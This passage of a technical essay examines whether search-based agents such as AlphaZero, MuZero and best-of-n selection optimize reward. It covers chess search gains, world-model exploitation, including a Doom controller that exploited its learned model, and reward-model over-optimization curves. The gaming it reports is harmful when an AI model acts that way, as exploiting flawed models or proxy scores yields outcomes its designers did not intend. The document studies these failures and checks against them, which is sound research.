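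A reply, apparently by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that the network is only a cache, a store of results that saves the search from repeating work. With enough search, every line of play reaches the end of the game, where the program uses the real result, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect its choice of move. A deep enough search will therefore reject a capture that loses the game. The reply also cites Go programs that gave up territory when they were ahead to make victory more certain, because their searches evaluated moves by wins and losses rather than by the margin of victory.

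Others say that AlphaZero pursues its learned value function. Except near the end of a game, its search stops long before a result, and the network estimates how good the position is. Whether that estimate approaches the true value depends on the environment. In a world with far too many actions to try, some of them irreversible, experience may never correct the estimate.

Turner's criterion of how much computation comes from search gives the odd result that AlphaZero is almost entirely a search, because at 800 simulations per move the search causes nearly all the network evaluations. His comments add a more useful condition, that the search must use the reward itself, but a system can meet this condition at some times and not at others. Few if any of AlphaZero's simulations reach the end of the game during the opening, but many do when checkmate is a few moves away. AlphaZero therefore chooses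 mostly by learned value early in a game and increasingly by real results towards the end.

The cache argument is correct in the limit for a finite game with exact rules. How quickly search approaches the limit is another matter. *Accelerating MCTS with Optimized Policies* (2026) gives a formula from earlier work for where Monte Carlo tree search, the family to which AlphaZero's search belongs, puts its visits. As simulations increase, the share of visits $\pi(a)$ approaches the distribution that maximizes

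$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}\;\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi).$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of each action, $P$ is the policy prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $C$ is a constant. The KL term penalizes moving away from the prior, here with each action weighted by its prior probability. Quadrupling $N$ halves the penalty.

Suppose the prior gives a quiet move 90% and a sacrifice 10%, while the estimated values are 0.5 for the quiet move and 0.6 for the sacrifice. With $C = 1.25$, the formula gives the sacrifice 25% of the visits after 100 simulations, 63% after 800 and 89% after 10,000, so the prior matters less as the number of simulations grows. But the 0.6 may be an average of the value network's estimates. If the sacrifice is really worth 0.4 and the search has not gone deep enough to show it, extra simulations make the system more likely to choose the sacrifice by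 mistake. The search corrects the value network's errors only where it reaches the real end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

This would take an enormous number of simulations. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 900 ways to play the next two moves, one by each side, so 800 simulations cannot try them all even once. The comparison with a cache is also imperfect because a cache returns stored answers, whereas a value network has to estimate the value of positions that have never been searched, which occur in nearly every game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, use a better test of convergence than playing strength, since a strong player may still play imperfectly. They study AlphaZero in Connect Four and Chomp, two games whose perfect play is known.

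MuZero is further from the limit the reply describes. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search converges to optimal play, but MuZero searches in a learned model. Unlimited search would therefore find the best plan according to that model, even if some of the model's reward predictions are wrong.

The dispute is partly about words. Everyone involved agrees that AlphaZero's training signal was the result of the game, that most of its leaf scores come from a network, and that a complete search would maximize the result. Turner uses "optimizes reward" for a system that chooses because of the reward signal, while the reply uses it for a system that gets closer to maximum reward the more it searches. No chess position can show whether AlphaZero pursues winning or reward, because the program rewards winning. A commenter on the same essay describes AlphaGo-style systems as direct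 maximizers guided by amortized heuristics, which fits all the agreed facts.

The factual disagreement is about positions that the value network gets wrong. If the cache description is accurate enough for practical purposes, more search should usually correct the error with a practical amount of compute. If AlphaZero is better described as pursuing its value function, it should keep steering towards overrated positions until the search looks beyond them. An experimenter can test this by increasing the number of simulations and comparing the chosen moves with known results.

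### How much search adds in chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero's network in three ways: playing the move with the highest policy probability, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best, and searching with 400 simulations. They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, and had every pair of agents play 400 games. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%.

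| Player | Highest policy probability | Best value after one move | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Braun's network | 1658 | – | 2456 (100), 2925 (1,000), 3114 (10,000), 3251 (100,000) |
| Small transformer, first setting | 1075 | 1028 | 1186 (100 simulations) |
| Small transformer, second setting | 1467 | 1078 | 1469 (100 simulations) |

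The first two rows share a scale. The others come from separate tests, so only the differences within each row are informative. AlphaZero gained 693 points from its search, including 215 from looking one move ahead and ranking the options by learned value. Leela gained 566 points from its search.

Chess puzzles give a rough idea of how often search changes AlphaZero's moves. On 10,000 puzzles, the policy alone solved 56.1% and the full search solved 95.6%, so search must have changed at least one move in at least 39.5% of them. Search probably changes moves less often in ordinary positions, because puzzles are positions where the right move is hard to find.

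Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network and tested it at increasing search budgets in 100-game matches against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, and the next three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137. The confidence intervals at 10,000 and 100,000 simulations do not overlap, so the search was still far from perfect play at 10,000. These results come from one trained network, but they support the practical side of the cache argument. In chess, where the rules are exact and this value network was evidently good enough, more search kept increasing the real reward.

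Search does not always help this much. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), the source of the table's last two rows, adding 100 simulations to a transformer raised its rating by 111 points in one training setting and by 2 in another. In the second setting, choosing moves with a separately trained value network gave a rating nearly 400 points lower than following the policy. According to the paper, this kind of search relies on a robust value model and a careful balance between policy and value.

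A strong network can also do without tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million human games to predict Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances of every legal move. The network reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament and solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose because the systems had different training and different information about the game. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that much of this performance depends on how training represents the values. With a better loss function, the same kind of transformer closed the gap to AlphaZero's search on puzzles.

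*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on games that Leela played by searching 600 positions per move, which means that much of the search had happened before the network played. The network reached a rating of 2374 by following its policy and 2466 by choosing the move with the best resulting value, against 2299 for the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from strong play that a system is searching.

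We also can't tell from the label "searchless" whether a system optimizes reward when it acts. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the label covers networks that choose a move in a single pass, networks that compare values after each legal move, and networks that use a short, fixed search. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues has no search tree, but it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, so it maximizes a learned prediction when it acts.

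Ratings from different groups of opponents are not comparable. On the chess site Lichess, the same transformer was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 rating beside 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but those two ratings come from a separate list for engines, so the gap between them and the transformer's rating doesn't measure what search contributes.

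### How much search adds in MuZero

MuZero keeps about nine-tenths of its performance when tested without search, provided that it searched throughout training. Search helps during training by supplying better targets and by choosing better actions to learn from, and Hamrick and colleagues measured these two effects separately. On the same 100-point scale, a version that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and otherwise acted from its prior, reached a median of 46.7. Using deeper search only to compute targets raised this to 68.5, and using search only to choose training actions raised it to 66.7.

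A second experiment varied the number of simulations that fully trained agents ran at test time, in every task except Go. Full MuZero beat the same agents without search by 7.4 points. Most tasks normally used 50 simulations or fewer, and raising the budget to 625 lowered the median by 4.7 points. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model accumulated as the search went deeper.

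Replacing the learned model with the real simulator improved the median by only about 2 points over normal MuZero, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. (The simulator also gave the search information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.) In a simplified Pacman game with unfamiliar mazes, performance began to fall after 125 simulations with the learned model. With the simulator, it rose for longer but had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. This decline despite an exact model again points to errors in the value function and the prior.

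These results show that a builder cannot count on a larger search budget to bring a system closer to the real reward, though they do not contradict the theorem about unlimited search. Braun's network improved up to 100,000 simulations, while MuZero often got worse within a few hundred.

### Four questions about a decision

A reviewer can avoid most of the verbal dispute by asking about particular decisions:

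1. **What quantity does the system rank candidates by when it acts?** If it ranks nothing, the code contains no maximization at decision time and Turner's argument applies.
2. **Does a program compute that quantity, or does a network predict it?** A system that ranks by a prediction pursues whatever the network predicts highly, including its mistakes.
3. **How often does the search change the action?** Record the action that the system would take without search and the one it takes with search, in the same states.
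4. **How often does the search reach real outcomes?** Count the simulations that end where an exact rule gives the reward, not where a network estimates it.

A low count on the third question can mean that the evaluator has little influence, or that the policy has already learned to do what the search would choose. Replacing the evaluator with an altered one distinguishes these cases. If the actions change straight away, the evaluator controls them.

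| System | Quantity ranked | Computed or learned | Effect of search | Real outcomes reached | What it maximizes when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive tic-tac-toe | Result under best play | Computed | Makes every choice | Always | The programmed reward |
| AIXI | Weighted future reward | Computed in theory | Makes every choice | Predicted outcomes only, to the full horizon | Expected reward signal |
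| AlphaZero | Average of leaf values and game results | Mostly learned | Large | Mainly near the end of a game | Learned value early, real results late |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards plus end value | Learned | Small in most tasks tested, large in Go and Acrobot | Never | Its own predictions |
| Dreamer | Nothing | – | None | – | Nothing explicit |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Score of each answer | Learned | Large, and grows with n | No | The reward model's score |
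| Policy-gradient model | Nothing | – | None | – | Nothing explicit |

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to play out every one. A program that does so needs no learned evaluator, so the dispute over AlphaZero does not apply to it. Here, "optimizes reward" means that the program maximizes the reward as written, so if the programmer accidentally gave 1 for a loss, the program would play to lose.

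AIXI searches to its full horizon, but it models the environment only with programs that fit its experience. It maximizes the reward signal it expects to receive, which may differ from the reward its designers intended. In this respect, AIXI is more like MuZero than a tic-tac-toe program.

Best-of-n on a language model is a clearer case than AlphaZero, because the reward model's scores alone decide which answer the system returns. With sixteen independent answers and no ties, the system returns an answer other than the first one 15 times out of 16. If the true reward depends on a person's judgment, the system ranks complete answers without observing that judgment. If the evaluator is instead a program that runs tests on each answer, the system ranks answers by a computed result, and the remaining question is whether passing the tests is what the designers wanted.

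Dreamer and the policy-gradient model have the same entries because neither ranks candidates when it acts. The entry "nothing explicit" describes only the program around the network. The network itself may have learned to search, as the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning* did. To learn what such a network optimizes, a reviewer has to test its behaviour in situations where getting the most reward and doing the intended task require different actions.

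## Checking the world model before planning in it

Model exploitation can mislead the drawer robot even if its reward model is perfect. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that brushing the handle opens the drawer in three steps, while a proper grip and pull takes eight. With a discount of 0.9, the brushing plan scores $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and the gripping plan scores about 0.43, so the planner picks brushing and the real drawer stays shut. The planner tends to choose plans that rely on errors like this because an imaginary shortcut reaches the reward sooner than any real plan can. Errors in the reward and value predictors can cause similar failures and need their own tests.

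### An agent trained in its own model of Doom

The best-known early case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a level of the video game Doom where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model on them to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible inside the world model. The controller, which had only 1,088 parameters, did no search when it acted, so this is a case of training in imagination, like Dreamer.

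In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Movement has neither effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the world model's hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

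To fix this, they made the world model more random. It predicted a probability distribution over the next image, and a temperature setting controlled how random each sample was. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and measured its average survival.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
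| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The two lowest temperatures produced controllers that did slightly worse than random play. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, which is a different fault from the fireball trick. Almost any controller survived, so the evolutionary algorithm had nothing to select on. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it did best. The predicted and real scores were closest at 1.30, so choosing the temperature with the most accurate forecast would have produced a worse controller.

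*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the phrase "model exploitation" partly to it.

### Two policies in the wrong order

The definition of an exploitable world model in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* comes down to two inequalities. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the return it earns in the world model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

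$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

An example from one of the paper's proofs adapts well to the drawer. Suppose a spring pulls the drawer shut, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds the drawer open. If it hooks a finger over the edge, it never slips. If it pinches the handle, it slips with a probability of 1% per step, and after that it earns nothing. The world model wrongly predicts the reverse, that the pinch never slips and the hook slips with a probability of 1% per step.

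With a discount of 0.99, the true return is 100 for hooking and about 50 for pinching. The model predicts the reverse, so the planner chooses pinching and earns half of what it could have, even though none of the model's transition probabilities is wrong by more than one percentage point. With a discount of 0.9, the true returns are 10 and about 9.2, so the same mistake loses only 8% of the return.

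Because only the order matters, a model that predicts 5 for hooking and 3 for pinching still leads to the right choice. A model that predicts the same return for every policy is not exploitable either, because it never puts two policies in the wrong order, but it is useless for planning. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.10 was close to such a model.

### Why almost every imperfect model has such a pair

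The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy that results from small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking in reality, or all the policies have the same return as each other, either in the model or in reality.

This follows from comparing two directions of change in the action probabilities at each policy: the one that raises the real return fastest and the one that raises the predicted return fastest. If they differ at some policy, a small change in the probabilities raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. The policies before and after that change are the two in the definition. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the set. Both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the paper uses this to show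 that agreement in one small region forces agreement everywhere. The model then ranks every policy correctly.

The theorem still applies if we discard the bad policies and keep only those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

For reward functions, a shorter list of policies can be safer. Skalse and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that, under mild conditions, for any true reward and any finite list of policies, there is another reward function that ranks the list differently without reversing any pair. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which would reverse every pair, but stops as soon as two policies tie. The resulting reward function no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it puts no pair in the wrong order.

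This proof does not work for world models, because a transition model has no negative (its probabilities cannot fall below 0 and must add up to 1) and the return does not depend linearly on those probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a task with three policies in which, whatever the dynamics, one earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between. Every world model ranks these three correctly, so planning among them is safe. This example shows only that a guarantee like the one for rewards cannot hold for every finite list. The example of the two grips shows that a list of two policies can be enough for exploitation. The paper leaves open which finite lists are safe. The near-inevitability theorem therefore does not apply to a planner that compares 256 action sequences, but such a planner has not been proven safe.

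The theorem guarantees that a badly ordered pair of policies exists, but it does not give the chance that a planner will pick the worse one. The loss from picking it may be tiny, since the two policies in the proof can be almost identical. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and a fully observed state, so it does not cover a robot with continuous joint positions and a camera.

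There is little evidence about harm outside the laboratory. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on. But a wrong model is enough to explain that accident. The accident would count as exploitation only if the car had preferred its plan because of the model's error.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

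To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. The result also needs a measure of the model's error, $\delta$. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. The largest of these differences over all states and actions is $\delta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

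$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. Raising it to 101 steps requires reducing the error to 0.0001. As a rule of thumb, planning ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the two grips reach it exactly, but other models can stay far below it. In a task with three states and a maximum return of 10, the paper compares the bound with the largest reversal it found for several models. One model had an error $\delta$ of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, although the bound allowed 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35. So $\delta$ is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous. It is also hard to measure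 on a real system, because it can depend on a single badly predicted transition, even one that no sensible plan would use.

Prediction errors build up over a plan. If each predicted transition has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a three-step plan has about a 3% chance of containing at least one wrong prediction. That chance rises to $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, for a 20-step plan and to about 63% for a 100-step plan.

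These figures are for a plan picked at random, whereas a planner picks the one with the highest score. Among 256 plans of 20 steps, about 47 contain a wrong transition. If one wrong transition in ten makes a plan look much better than it is, about 5 of the plans contain such an error, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If these errors are large enough to determine which plan scores highest, the planner almost always picks a plan that does worse than predicted, even though its model predicts 82% of the plans correctly.

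Real errors are not independent. After one wrong prediction, the model has to continue from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next error more likely. But many errors don't affect the reward. The calculation is a reason to measure the model's errors, but its percentages aren't estimates for a particular robot.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

Jinke He and colleagues measured how well MuZero's world model predicts the results of actions MuZero would not normally take. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave, starting from states the agents had reached in play.

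When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, up to the longest sequences the models had learned to predict (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors on the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, which is meant to find something better than the current policy.

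To test planning itself, they next removed the policy prior from the search and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but far less well than the same search using the real game instead of the model. With the prior restored and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

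MuZero normally searches with its prior and value network, so these failures don't measure how well it ordinarily plays. The accuracy tests also recorded the size of each error but not its direction, and only overestimates steer a planner toward the mispredicted actions. The results do show that this kind of world model cannot support an unrestricted search. They cover three deterministic games, and He and colleagues caution against extending them to world models trained with different objectives.

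By contrast, Spieler and Behnke found only a small average difference between predicted and actual returns when they checked the Dreamer version of Dream-MPC for exploitation on Acrobot. They used three training runs, with ten test episodes for each. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough to keep the difference small and that replanning may have compensated for model errors, but they acknowledge that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. An average can also hide errors, because overpredictions in some episodes cancel underpredictions in others.

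The two findings are consistent if the model's error depends on how far a plan strays from familiar behaviour. Dream-MPC's plans stay close to those of a trained policy, so it seldom uses the model to predict the results of unusual behaviour. He and colleagues' search, which had no prior, did so constantly. An error rate measured on the policy's ordinary behaviour can therefore be accurate for a planner like Dream-MPC and far too low for a search without a prior.

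### Checks and repairs

The most direct check is to record the return the world model predicts for each chosen plan and compare it with the return the agent receives. In Doom at the lowest temperature, this would have exposed the problem immediately. The check takes more care when the planner replans at every step, because the agent then carries out only the first action of each plan. The builder has to run some plans to the end, in a simulator or somewhere a failure would do little harm.

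Even a model that is right on average will normally overpredict the returns of the chosen plans somewhat, because of the optimizer's curse, so it helps to also run a random sample of the rejected plans. Their prediction errors give a baseline for the chosen plans' errors, and comparing the two groups' real returns shows whether the model ranks plans correctly.

Short rollouts leave less time for errors to build up. In the calculation above, TD-MPC2's three-step plans would go wrong 3% of the time. But a short plan relies more on the value function at its end. When Spieler and Behnke lengthened the horizon of Dream-MPC, performance fell in some tasks. They suspect the cause was errors in the model, especially beyond the horizon it had learned to predict.

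Replanning starts every search from the observed state, so the errors of one plan do not carry over into the next. But a consistent error in the model recurs in every plan. A robot that brushes the handle and then observes a closed drawer will brush it again, because the model still predicts that this will open the drawer. Replanning also comes too late to prevent damage from the first action, such as knocking over a cup.

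An ensemble can reveal where the world model lacks data. The builder trains several dynamics models with different starting weights or training samples, and treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. Suppose three models predict returns of 10, 9 and 2 for one plan, and all three predict 6 for another. The first plan has the higher average, 7, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to about 3.4, so the planner picks the second, which stays at 6. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two methods of this kind for learning from a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the predicted return, and MOReL ends an imagined episode when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

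Both methods also steer the system away from good plans in unfamiliar situations. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, for example if the drawer was already ajar in every recording of a light touch. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, likewise concludes that uncertainty estimates reduce the problem but do not fully solve it. Dream-MPC's ensemble consists of value functions, so it does not directly measure disagreement about the dynamics.

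Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model itself. Their method, RENEW, relies on people's ability to spot impossible physics easily, even in tasks they could not demonstrate. A judge compares two clips and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because a judge asked which clip does better at the task may prefer a robot that reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall to one that takes seven steps around it. Training on that answer would reinforce the model's error of letting robots pass through walls.

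The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the clip's probability under the world model in place of its reward. For clips of a single step, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the predicted chance that the judge picks A is simply

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

If the world model gives the real movement a probability of 0.2 and the movement through the wall 0.6, the formula gives the judge only a 25% chance of picking the real one. When the judge picks the real movement, training makes it more likely in the model and the impossible one less likely. RENEW concentrates its questions on states where the three models in an ensemble disagree, and remeasures the disagreement after each round.

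Learning dynamics from comparisons alone took about a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In ten-by-ten mazes, RENEW used 1,600 labels to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels from randomly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

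A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all of these labels, so the experiments do not show how well the method copes with human mistakes. The environments were small, and the main results cover prediction accuracy and uncertainty, not the returns of a planner that uses the repaired model. If errors were spread evenly, a 20-step plan at 97.2% accuracy would still contain at least one wrong transition 43% of the time, down from 93% before the repair.

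## Setting n in best-of-n selection with a reward model

In best-of-n selection with a language model, a reward model scores n answers drawn independently from a starting policy, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. Increasing n leads to better answers if the scores are accurate, but if they are not, it can lead to the selection of answers that the reward model overrates. Robots can select movements in the same way, and programs can select answers by running tests, but most research on setting n concerns language models and learned reward models.

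### How far best-of-n moves the choice

Rank every answer that the starting policy could give by its score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a level $u$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$. Putting this density into the definition of KL divergence gives

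$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | KL divergence, at most | Average percentile of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998 |

The formula is exact if no two draws tie, and otherwise it is an upper limit. For example, a policy that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability can move by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however many answers the system draws. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the limit is close to the true value for them.

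Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws, so selection makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. An answer that the starting policy gives once in a million draws remains rare at n = 64, even if the reward model rates it far above everything else.

### The first measured curves

Measuring over-optimization takes many human judgments, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the results with the gold model.

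They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and found that it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

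Both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model, and larger models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

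Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a builder cannot reuse one method's KL limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithmic term may not be meaningful.

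The gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues print the answers that one proxy model selected at various n. At n = 10 it correctly picked a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't account for any errors in the gold model itself.

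### Finding the peak

The best-of-n curve is highest where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The peak is therefore at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing them, so take invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, with a true reward of 0.8. Squaring $d$ gives a KL divergence of 4, and solving

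$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} = 4$$

gives n ≈ 147.

The curve is very flat near its peak. It gives 0.72 at n = 16, 0.79 at n = 64, 0.76 at n = 1,024 and 0.53 at n = 60,000. Drawing 64 answers instead of 147 reduces the gain by about 1% and saves more than half of the computation.

The best n is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ is really 0.25, the best n is about 34, and if it is 0.15, the best n is about 3,300. But using n = 147 gives 94% of the best possible gain in either case. A rough estimate is therefore good enough, and when two values of n give similar results, the smaller one takes less compute and leaves less room for errors that the measurements missed.

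### How preference data limits n

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, which combines two limits. Suppose that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A system that moves a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy can then raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and in this model it contains no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the system can do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ answers. Together, the limits are

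$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit explains why the true reward initially grows with the square root of KL. The second implies that the gain stops growing once $K$ passes roughly $\ln(pM)$. Since $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$ in best-of-n, a builder with ten times as many comparisons could raise n about tenfold. This scaling rule doesn't give a starting value for n, because $p$ is a theoretical quantity that is hard to measure for a real reward model.

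Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training much smaller reward models. They then found the highest gold score for each reward model on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. This is weak evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$, though the evidence is stronger for the two larger models without label noise. On either of these two curves, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak score by about as much as the previous one, or slightly less.

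These fits test the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. A builder who collects more labels for the same prompts may gain less.

### Coverage and pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what best-of-n can guarantee when the builder knows only the reward model's root-mean-square error, $\varepsilon$, on answers from the starting policy. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on returned answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The average error on a returned answer is therefore at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, a bound that grows with n.

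If n is small, the draws may not include a good answer. This risk depends on coverage, which compares the starting policy with a better policy that the builder wants to match. Each answer the better policy gives has a ratio, which is its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The coverage coefficient, $C$, is the average of these ratios over the better policy's answers, and a lower value is better. If 25% of the starting policy's answers are correct, and the better policy gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones, then each correct answer is four times as likely under the better policy, so $C = 4$.

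For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

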